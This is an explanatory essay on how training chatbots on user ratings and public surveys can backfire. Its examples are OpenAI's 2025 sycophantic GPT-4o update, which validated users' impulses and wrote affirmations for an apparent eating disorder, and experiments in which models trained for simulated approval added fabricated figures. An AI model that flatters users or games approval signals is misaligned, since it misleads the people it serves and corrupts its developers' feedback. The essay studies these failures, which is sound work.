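Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question, or rate single answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these judgements, so it can score new answers without anyone reading them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

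A reward model is what economists call a reduced-form relationship, because it links features of answers to approval using answers that earlier models wrote. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already pointed out that a reward model depends on the distribution of answers it learned from. Training the language model to score well shifts its answers away from that distribution, just as a new policy rule changes the conditions under which economists estimated their equations.

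### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), provides most of the detail.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no weights or experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how much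 the thumbs data contributed.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before but had no release test for it. The company trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

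The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. Such examples show that the model could respond this way, but OpenAI gave no figures for how many users were affected.

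OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before every release and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results were good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and to users' long-term satisfaction, and let people choose between several default personalities.

### Why a thumbs-up became weaker evidence of a helpful answer

The way a deployed model behaves between one retraining and the next can be called a behaviour regime. Under the old regime, a thumbs-up was fairly good evidence that an answer had helped. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80 per cent of helpful answers, 70 per cent of unhelpful answers that flatter them and 20 per cent of other unhelpful answers. These rates are invented, and they stay the same while training makes the model more flattering:

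| Out of 100 answers | Old behaviour | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 70 | 50 |
| Unhelpful but flattering | 2 | 40 |
| Other unhelpful | 28 | 10 |
| Answers that get a thumbs-up | 63 | 70 |
| Share of thumbs-ups that go to helpful answers | 89% | 57% |

The new model gives fewer helpful answers but gets more thumbs-ups, so it wins an A/B test based on ratings. Unlike economists assessing an untried policy, OpenAI could collect data under the new behaviour. But it judged that behaviour partly by the same kind of rating it had just trained the model to earn.

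Users in this example rate answers the same way before and after the update, so a developer who knew the three rates could have predicted the fall from 89 to 57 per cent without modelling anyone's expectations. The example illustrates Goodhart's law and resembles Haavelmo's example, where the observed relationship depended on the banks' own behaviour.

Lucas's mechanism would require the rates themselves to change because users had learned how the model behaves, which could well happen over time. Praise is informative if a model gives it only to good essays, but once users realise that the model praises every essay, they have reason to ignore it, much as Lucas's suppliers respond less to their own price when all prices are erratic. The 70 per cent in the example would then fall.

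Some evidence suggests that people react in this way. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found complaints about lost trust in about 1.3 per cent of the user discussions it examined, including one from a user who could no longer trust ChatGPT's evaluations. This is a share of discussions, so it does not show how many users felt that way. In an experiment reported in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people rated the moves of a virtual dog, and whether they rated a move positively or negatively depended partly on how well the dog had behaved earlier.

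The April update probably did not last long enough for much learning of this kind, and many who complained may have disliked the flattery from the start. The failure therefore looks mainly like Goodhart's mechanism. Lucas's mechanism would matter more if a developer kept a flattering model in service for months. OpenAI came close to making this point when it admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

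### How strongly people reward flattery

This explanation also requires people to reward flattery enough to affect training. Experiments suggest that many do, within limits. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), quality ratings rose until answers became affirming, then fell once they became sycophantic.

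The preference for validating answers is weaker in the kind of data that developers use for training. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how much answers validated the user in three sets of human comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from different models, the preferred answer was more validating in 28 per cent of comparisons, less validating in 20 per cent, and tied in the rest. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values in five countries, the two shares were almost equal.

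The average also does not show a large difference in the cases that matter most, where a user's claim about a moral or personal matter was wrong. In those cases, the more validating answer had a 23-percentage-point advantage on Chatbot Arena and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Which answers raters favor therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge.

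Even a weak preference can have a large effect, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Preference training seems to increase sycophancy less often than many researchers assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

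Ratings are therefore probably not the main source of sycophancy in language models generally. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, which explained why one update was worse than the version before it. But it is a reason to be cautious about blaming the thumbs-up button alone, since OpenAI changed several other things at the same time.

### When users choose the model that agrees with them

The example above assumes that the same people rate both versions, but users can leave. Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users, and its political answers please 80 per cent of the Democrats and 40 per cent of the Republicans, so its overall approval is 60 per cent. If Republicans leave until Democrats make up 80 per cent of its users, approval rises to 72 per cent, although the answers are the same and nobody has changed their mind. A developer who retrains on these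 ratings will move the model further towards the users who stayed.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, studied whether this could split AI models along party lines. Their evidence that people sort themselves comes from a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use in a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10 percentage points in an early task and 20 points in the paid one. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found stronger sorting when the bots were designed to lean left or right, with 89 per cent of liberals choosing the left-leaning bot and 64 per cent of conservatives the right-leaning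 one.

The evidence on what happens next comes from simulations. Törnberg and colleagues made two copies of each of three open models and trained them on feedback from artificial users, whose preferences they took from Pew opinion surveys. For each model, one copy's users were 90 per cent Democrats and the other's 90 per cent Republicans. The two copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, and chose different answers on 12 to 41 per cent of them, depending on the model. In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average.

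The size of this effect is weak evidence about commercial products. With gentler training, copies of two of the models gave different answers to only 3 to 4 per cent of questions. Some of the divergence may also be random, because Törnberg and colleagues did not train pairs of copies on the same mix of users for comparison. In a smaller test with one run per condition, drawing both copies' feedback from the whole population reduced the divergence from 32 to 4 per cent.

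They then simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models. In each round, users tended to pick a model close to their own politics. Each model then moved 5 per cent of the way towards the average view of its users, and slightly back towards neutral. Small initial differences between the models grew, and their audiences became increasingly separate. The effect largely disappeared when they shuffled the feedback between models. The effect also depended on how much users cared about political fit, and the main simulation used a value near the top of the range that the human experiment supports.

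Nobody has yet shown that real users would notice the differences such training creates and switch models because of them. If users did switch, the process would be closer to Lucas's argument than the April update was, because people's decisions would depend on how the developer's model behaves. But Lucas emphasized expectations, and the simulated users respond only to a model's current position and don't anticipate its next retraining.

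### Training for the approval of a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used simulated people throughout training. They asked two open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts that stayed true to the source material. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 characters simulated by another language model chose between two versions. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained the writing model to predict the characters' comments.

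The trained models usually won more approval and usually became less honest. The table gives some of the results for the second method:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | figures not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
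| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | figures not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's headline figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent in the third row. Its abstract also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but in the detailed results the gain is for Llama and the rise is for Qwen. The measure of disinformation counts only added numbers, so it would miss a false claim that contains none.

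Some of the harms also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they gave the characters an age, income and education instead of a life story, populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign speeches did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Only one test of the trained models' appeal used real people, and it covered only Llama's sales pitches. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent, close to the simulated result. This suggests that the characters were a reasonable guide to what makes a pitch attractive, but it does not show that the false claims attracted people. The result is also less certain than El and Zou's calculation implies, because they treated the choices as independent when only 38 people had made them.

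The simulated customers could not learn from experience. One of the trained model's pitches described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description. A real buyer who found the claim false might distrust the next pitch, but the simulated customers never receive the product. The experiment therefore isolates Goodhart's mechanism from Lucas's. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabricated information, which could make training on their feedback safer. Such training could also favour false claims that customers cannot check.

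## Public surveys that set how AI systems behave

Besides collecting ratings of single answers, some AI developers ask members of the public what a model should do and use the replies to revise the rules they train it to follow. Surveys, ratings and votes are value measurements, meaning ways of finding out what people want or approve of. A survey avoids one weakness of the thumbs-up button, because people who enjoy a flattering answer can still say they don't want a flattering model. But people answer while living with the current model, and the developer uses their answers to design the next one.

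### Early experiments

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules that won broad support and described the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The model performed about as well as one trained on the company's own rules and showed less social bias. The project did not test whether the voters would choose the same rules after months of using the model.

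OpenAI funded ten teams to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, "even day-to-day". OpenAI concluded that surveys should go deep enough to reach values that rarely change and be repeated often enough to catch the changes that do happen.

OpenAI gave no figures, and some of the movement was probably noise. If a team surveys 100 different people each day and opinion is evenly split, the result will differ by 10 points or more from one day to the next about one time in six, even if nobody changes their mind. News can also change people's minds quickly. These daily changes are not evidence for Lucas's mechanism, because models are not retrained from one day to the next. But a developer has to know how much answers vary when the model stays the same before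 attributing any change to a new one.

### OpenAI's survey of August 2025

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), pilot studies with around 1,000 people informed some of the changes it made that February. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All participants could read English, and roughly a third lived in the United States.

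Participants ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI chose requests where people might reasonably disagree about the right reply. GPT-4o wrote one of the four replies, and OpenAI generated the other three to represent different opinions about how to answer. Participants also explained their rankings and rated criteria for a good reply.

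OpenAI compared these rankings with its rules by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies using the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted pairs of replies, two unrelated rankings would agree on about half of them by chance. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. Part of the agreement may therefore come from earlier value measurements rather than the rules.

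OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the wording that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher's method was slower but caught things the automated one missed, such as that participants wanted the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

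After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals and refused or postponed others. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives the wording of one adopted change. The rule previously allowed "general persuasive political content" and now allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, party or politician. Both versions forbid content that exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

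The same summary describes two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants favoured political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit campaign messages written for individual voters or segments of voters. A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

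The survey therefore influenced the rules without determining them. Someone who ranks one tailored political message highly has no reason to think about the effect of millions of such messages, but OpenAI's reviewers did consider that effect. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they approved of the final changes, so it could not be sure it had understood their views.

### Developments in 2026

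*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released around 15,000 criteria that participants in the 2025 survey had written or rated for 986 requests. Some of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary, and another is that it should include the relevant Islamic context.

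The researchers then tested whether the criteria could predict how people would rank new replies to 140 of the requests. They recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. In both groups, people preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time. The criteria matched the average ranking of the whole crowd more often, on about three quarters of pairs.

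The similar results for new participants suggest that the criteria were not peculiar to the people who wrote them, but they don't show that anyone's preferences were stable over time. Returning participants ranked one reply from the first study against two new ones, so the researchers could not check whether anybody had reversed an earlier choice. Repeating a few pairs from the first study would have let them check this.

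Public surveys are still only one of several reasons for changing the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback alongside problems staff notice, new safety policies and new products, and employees from across the company approve the final text. The August 2026 update covered chatbots' relationships with teenagers, questions with false premises, and clarity about what a model can do, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not attribute these changes to a survey. In a 2026 post on training models to have beneficial traits, OpenAI wrote that the choice of values "requires societal deliberation and collective input".

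### The Lucas critique as an analogy

Lucas wrote about households and firms, so his argument applies to these surveys only by analogy. The analogy needs three premises:

1. People's answers depend on their values, on the AI behaviour they have lived with, on the behaviour they expect, and on what they think the developer will do with their answers.
2. Retraining changes the behaviour that people live with and expect. It also gives them evidence about what developers do with surveys, and it may change their values.
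3. The developer chooses the new behaviour using answers that people gave under the old one.

If all three hold, a survey describes what people want while AI systems behave one way, and may poorly predict what they will want once that behaviour changes. Like Lucas's syllogism, this argument shows that the answers can change but not by how much.

Answers to the question "Should an AI model point out a flaw in your plans when you haven't asked for its opinion?" can depend on people's experience and expectations. Someone who has spent a year with a flattering model may say yes, then say no after a year with a model that finds fault with everything. It is also easier to say yes if you expect one useful warning a month than if you have heard that the next model will interrupt every task.

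People's answers may also depend on how they think the survey will be used. A user who believes her answer will set the default for everyone might say yes to warnings to protect inexperienced users, while planning to switch them off for herself. After years of good warnings, some people may also care less about working things out alone, which would be a change in their values.

Some of these reversals come from how developers word the question. Suppose that everyone would like a model to be at 6 on a ten-point scale of bluntness, and the current model is at 3. If a developer asks whether it should be blunter, everyone will say yes. If the developer treats this as a lasting preference and moves the model to 9, everyone will then want it to be gentler. Everyone's ideal is still 6, and they would have given that answer both times if the developer had asked for their ideal level. In *The Public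 as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien similarly found that Americans' support for more defence spending fell as spending rose.

OpenAI's survey largely avoided this problem because participants ranked complete replies instead of asking for more or less of something. But even an ideal of 6 may depend on the model. People might accept much blunter criticism from a model that is usually right, so the 6 would also be a reduced-form relationship. Reading one blunt reply is also different from using a blunt model regularly.

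Lucas's mechanism applies when people change their survey answers because of what they expect from the AI model or the survey. People can also change their answers because they have learned from experience, without forecasting anything. A change in their values would be a more serious problem, because Lucas's remedy relies on treating tastes as deep parameters, meaning that they stay the same when policy changes.

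In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) have already used the Lucas critique in AI alignment research, but to test a statistical method. They estimated how 4,307 Americans divided their day between work, leisure, sleep and other activities, then compared the weights behind these choices with those behind the choices of five language models. Citing Lucas, they also changed the mix of people in the data and checked whether the estimated weights stayed the same. The test is reasonable for that purpose, but it can't show that preferences stay the same after a model is retrained, because nobody in the data was responding to a new policy.

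### Answers meant to teach the model

The best-supported part of the analogy is that people's answers can depend on what they think the answers will be used for. In *The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making* (2024), Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. Participants who were told that their decisions would train an AI system to make proposals refused unfair offers more often than other participants did, even though each refusal cost them money.

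Participants refused more often even when they would not face the AI system themselves. They kept doing so when they returned to play and the researchers told them that their decisions would no longer train anything. So measuring their values once had changed the behaviour that the next measurement would record.

A similar experiment used a music recommender. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Sarah Cen and colleagues told some participants that the system learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned mainly from how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons nearly twice as often. Both experiments predate 2025 and neither involved a chatbot, but they isolate the effect well because the groups differed only in what they were told about the training.

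Someone who answers in a way meant to influence an AI system may still be reporting their preferences accurately. For example, a person who turns down money to teach a machine fairness may be showing the developer exactly how they want it to behave. But the developer would be wrong to treat those refusals as evidence of how that person normally plays.

Exaggeration is a more serious problem for surveys. Participants in the 2025 survey rated criteria from −10 to 10, and Hitzig and colleagues used the average rating when scoring replies. About 17 people, on average, contributed to each request. If one of them reports 10 instead of an honest 5, the average rises by about 0.3. That matters only when opinion is closely divided, but an organised group could move the average much further. Hitzig and colleagues offer the scores as a way to study disagreement, but if a developer trained a model on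 those scores, people with strong views would have a reason to exaggerate.

Developers can reduce the incentive to misreport, but the resulting model may be worse. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, proves that standard training methods can go badly wrong even if only one participant misreports. It also proves that a method that gives nobody a reason to misreport can produce a much worse model than honest answers would allow. These are worst cases, and most people who take a survey for a small payment probably don't think about how to manipulate it. That could change once people have seen a survey alter a product they use every day.

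### Values before and after a short conversation

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether talking to an AI model changes people's values. The researchers recruited 200 American adults and preregistered their plans before collecting data. Each participant worked through three real dilemmas from an online forum, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when your partner likes the city you live in now. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

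In the questionnaire, participants rated 19 short descriptions of people from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The researchers used these ratings to calculate a personal focus score, which is higher when someone gives more weight to success, pleasure and independence, and lower when they give more weight to tradition, security and other people's welfare.

Nobody used AI in the first and third rounds. In the second, three groups of 50 people talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The models' instructions were to help people think without recommending anything, and did not mention values. A fourth group read a fixed AI-generated text about the same dilemma.

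Relative to the readers, personal focus rose by 0.51 standard deviations among people who talked to ChatGPT, 0.46 with Claude and 0.37 with Gemini. These increases were 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. They came mainly from higher ratings for achievement and power, while participants' reported concern for other people barely fell. By the end of the next task, the differences from the readers were between −0.06 and 0.08 points. About a third of the gap closed because the readers' own personal focus had risen, so the groups that talked to a model did not fully return to their starting levels.

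The experiment is evidence that a survey taken straight after a conversation with a model can record priorities that the conversation has temporarily changed. If a developer asks about values through a chatbot, or in a pop-up at the end of a chat, it will partly measure the influence of its own model. Rahman and colleagues suggest asking people before the conversation or some time after it. OpenAI's participants in 2025 read fixed replies, so their situation was closer to that of the readers in this experiment.

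The cause of the shift is less clear. The median participant who talked to a model spent nearly four minutes longer on the second round than the median reader, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift. Every dilemma also set personal interests against obligations to others, which may have made this kind of shift more likely.

The experiment is weaker evidence about retraining, because it compared talking with reading instead of an old model with a new one. Three companies' models moved people by similar amounts, differing by at most 0.15 points, well within what chance could produce. If switching from one company's model to another's makes so little difference, a single retraining may make even less. But with 50 people per group, the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference of less than about 0.37 points.

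The experiment also can't show what months of use would do. Suppose each conversation adds 0.4 points to someone's personal focus, and a tenth of their total shift remains when the next conversation begins. Between conversations, their personal focus would settle about 0.04 points above normal, however many they had. If half remained, it would settle 0.4 points above normal. A permanent effect of 0.005 points per conversation would be too small to detect in this experiment, but it would add up to a full point after 200 conversations.

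The later measurements can't distinguish these cases. Each comparison in the third round has a margin of error of about 0.26 points, judging from the precision that Rahman and colleagues report, and the round took place only minutes after the conversation. The researchers also did not ask participants how AI models should behave, so the experiment does not show whether a shift in values would change the answers that a developer uses.

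### Whether one survey could last for years

Psychologists generally find that people's ranking of their basic values changes slowly, over years. Rahman and colleagues accept this and interpret their own result as a temporary change in which values came to mind. If a developer's survey mostly measures these basic values, retraining a model would hardly change the results, and one good survey could serve for several generations of models.

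Although values change slowly, they aren't fixed. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 30-minute exercise meant to make people care more about others still had an effect four weeks later. In another, five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements shifted them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. These interventions pushed people in a chosen direction, which ordinary use of AI may not do. The results also suggest that a developer has more reason to worry about a model that consistently favours one side than about conversation with AI in general.

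Broad values are probably the most stable thing a survey can measure, but they leave open many decisions about how a model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent of them, but some meant that the model should cite sources, some wanted it to rely on experts, and some wanted it to state unpopular views. A developer could safely assume that people will still want truthful models in 2030, but would still not know which of these behaviours to train for.

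People also disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safety rules should be. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe these opinions as "top of mind" and think recent news and people's familiarity with AI probably influenced the answers. Opinions like these are much more likely to change when the model changes.

A developer could ask people about broad values and then work out what those values imply for a new model, much as economists do with deep parameters. Alternatively, it could ask about specific behaviour and expect to repeat the survey. The first option depends on the developer's judgement about how to apply the values, and people may disagree with that judgement. For specific behaviour, repeating the survey is safer until somebody has measured how fast the answers change.

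### Tests that would decide it

A developer could test the analogy by extending the A/B tests described earlier, which usually compare ratings over a short period. It would give a retrained model to randomly chosen users, keep the others on the old one, and ask both groups the same questions about how a model *should* behave, before the release and for months afterwards. If the two groups' answers diverge, the new behaviour has changed what people say they want.

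This staggered release would capture only experience. If the company announces the change publicly, both groups will adjust their expectations, and comparing them will remove the effect, just as comparing American states removed changes in national beliefs about the Federal Reserve. Each of the other influences needs its own random assignment:

| Possible cause of a changed answer | What the developer assigns at random | When people answer |
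|---|---|---|
| Experience of the new behaviour | Who gets the retrained model now and who gets it six months later | Before the release and every month afterwards |
| Expectations about the new behaviour | Who receives an accurate description of the change in advance | While everyone still has the old model |
| Expected use of the answer | Who answers a survey that will help train a model and who answers one for research only | At any time |

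Adding a questionnaire about basic values to the first test would show whether people's answers change because their values have changed. The test should have people rate both broad principles and specific replies, because if the case for infrequent surveys is right, their ratings of the principles will stay stable even if their ratings of the replies do not.

The surveys would have to be larger than those developers have run so far. If half of people agree with a statement, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups 80 per cent of the time takes about 1,600 people in each group. A survey of 1,000 people split into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. Questioning the same people before and after the release would reduce the number required and show how often people change their answers when their model has not changed.

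The comparison could still go wrong. People who dislike the retrained model may stop using it, so the developer has to survey everyone it originally assigned, including those who left. Users with the old model may read about the new one or see its answers at work, which would make the measured effect too small. If the retrained model is also better at mathematics or programming, that may lead people to judge its manner more kindly. The two versions should therefore differ only in the behaviour the developer wants to test, such as how often the model criticises a plan without being asked.

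A cheaper first step would be to bring back participants from an earlier survey after the resulting model has been in use for several months. They could rank some of the original replies again, mixed with replies from the new model, without knowing which is which. OpenAI has already brought back several hundred of its participants. Without a group that kept the old model, the results could not prove that retraining had caused any change. But if people's rankings changed no more than they do over a few weeks with the same model, the developer would have little reason to repeat the survey after every retraining.

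## What happens when models are retrained again and again

If people's answers change whenever a model changes, the developer can repeat the survey after every retraining and train the next model on the new answers. Each new model may change the answers again, so this works only if the changes shrink from one round to the next. Even then, the developer has to ask what the answers have settled on. Economists faced the same problem with published forecasts long before Lucas.

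### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. People act on a forecast published with enough authority, and their actions change the outcome. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of later work in computer science, Morgenstern thought this effect necessarily invalidated economic forecasts.

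Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 in a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon made a similar argument about elections the same year. They showed that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for people's reactions. Let R be the function that gives the outcome for each published forecast. A forecast comes true if

forecast = R(forecast)

Suppose a candidate would win 70 per cent of the vote if the forecast were zero, and loses 0.4 points for every point in the forecast because some supporters stay home when victory looks safe. A forecast of 60 per cent then produces a result of 46 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent comes true.

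Such a forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. At a forecast of 0 per cent the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100 per cent it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 100 per cent. Without continuity there may be no such forecast. For example, if every driver takes a bridge when the forecast puts its use below half of capacity, and nobody takes it otherwise, any published forecast will be wrong.

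Rational expectations involve the same kind of consistency, since people's forecasts have to be right in a world where they act on them. Proving that a self-consistent forecast exists doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know R find it. The forecaster could publish a number, see what happens and publish the result as the next forecast. In the election example, the forecasts would go from 60 to 46, then 52 and 49, and approach 50. If voters reacted by 1.5 points instead of 0.4, and 50 were still the self-consistent forecast, the series would be 60, 35, 72.5 and 16, moving further from 50 each time.

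### When retraining settles

A developer who retrains a model on fresh data does much the same as this forecaster. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the modern theory and shares its main title with the later survey. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

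Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's settings (Lucas used it for people's behaviour) and D(θ) for the data people generate while that model is in use. At each retraining, the developer chooses the θ with the lowest error on the data generated under the previous model. The framework doesn't specify why the data change, so it covers manipulation and habit as well as changed expectations.

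Their simplest example is a biased coin. Each coin has a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The coin comes up heads with probability

0.5 + mX + eθX

and the model predicts 0.5 + θX. The number m is the coin's own bias, and e measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. Take m = 0.1 and e = 0.2, and start with a model that predicts 50 per cent for every coin, so θ is 0. Coins with X = +1 come up heads 60 per cent of the time, so the developer retrains the model to θ = 0.1. That prediction raises the share of heads to 62 per cent, so the next θ is 0.12, and the one after that is 0.124.

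Retraining settles at θ = m/(1 − e) = 0.125. The model then predicts a 62.5 per cent chance of heads for coins with X = +1, and 62.5 per cent of them come up heads. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data its deployment produces returns the same model.

A stable model need not have the lowest possible error. The average squared error of a model in use is

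0.25 − 2mθ + (1 − 2e)θ²

which is lowest at θ = m/(1 − 2e), or about 0.167. This model is performatively optimal. It predicts heads 66.7 per cent of the time for coins with X = +1, when the true figure is 63.3, so it is overconfident. Its error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2333 against 0.2344), because its bolder predictions make the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

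Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model under three conditions. The error must curve upwards strongly enough as θ moves away from its best value, and its slope must not change too abruptly when the data change. The data must also not be too sensitive to the model. With γ for the strength of the curve, β for how fast the slope can change and ε for the sensitivity, the requirement is

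ε < γ/β

Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, each round cuts the distance to a fifth, so three rounds remove more than 99 per cent of it. If the factor were 0.95, removing 99 per cent would take 90 rounds, or seven and a half years of monthly retraining. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) also notes that convergence slows as the model's influence approaches the limit.

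The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasises that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the conditions fails. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that it may settle far from the optimum, or in different places depending on the starting model. Large language models don't meet the first condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a chatbot will settle.

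Perdomo and colleagues show that when the conditions do hold, stable and optimal models are close together. But a developer who sees only the data from a stable model can't check how close. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts them. To find a better model, the developer would need to know how people would behave under a model that hasn't been released. Lucas raised the same difficulty about untried policies.

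The basic framework also assumes that the same model produces the same data no matter when the developer releases it. This leaves out people who change gradually with experience, or who react to news of the next retraining. Researchers have since extended the theory to some gradual responses.

### A survey that settles at 8 when people first wanted 4

Suppose a developer asks people how much praise a chatbot should give, on a scale from 0 to 10. People who have never used a chatbot would choose 4. Users get accustomed to praise, so each point of praise in the current model raises the amount they want by half a point:

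answer = 4 + 0.5 × praise in the current model

The developer sets the first model's level of praise to 4 and each later model's level to the latest survey answer. The answers are 6, then 7, then 7.5, and they approach 8. At 8, users get as much praise as they ask for, so further surveys won't reveal a problem, even though 8 is twice what people would have wanted without the loop.

In this example, the developer could recover the 4 after two surveys. Raising praise from 4 to 6 raised the answer from 6 to 7, so each point of praise adds half a point to the answer. The first model's 4 points of praise therefore added 2 points to the first answer of 6, and subtracting those 2 points leaves 4.

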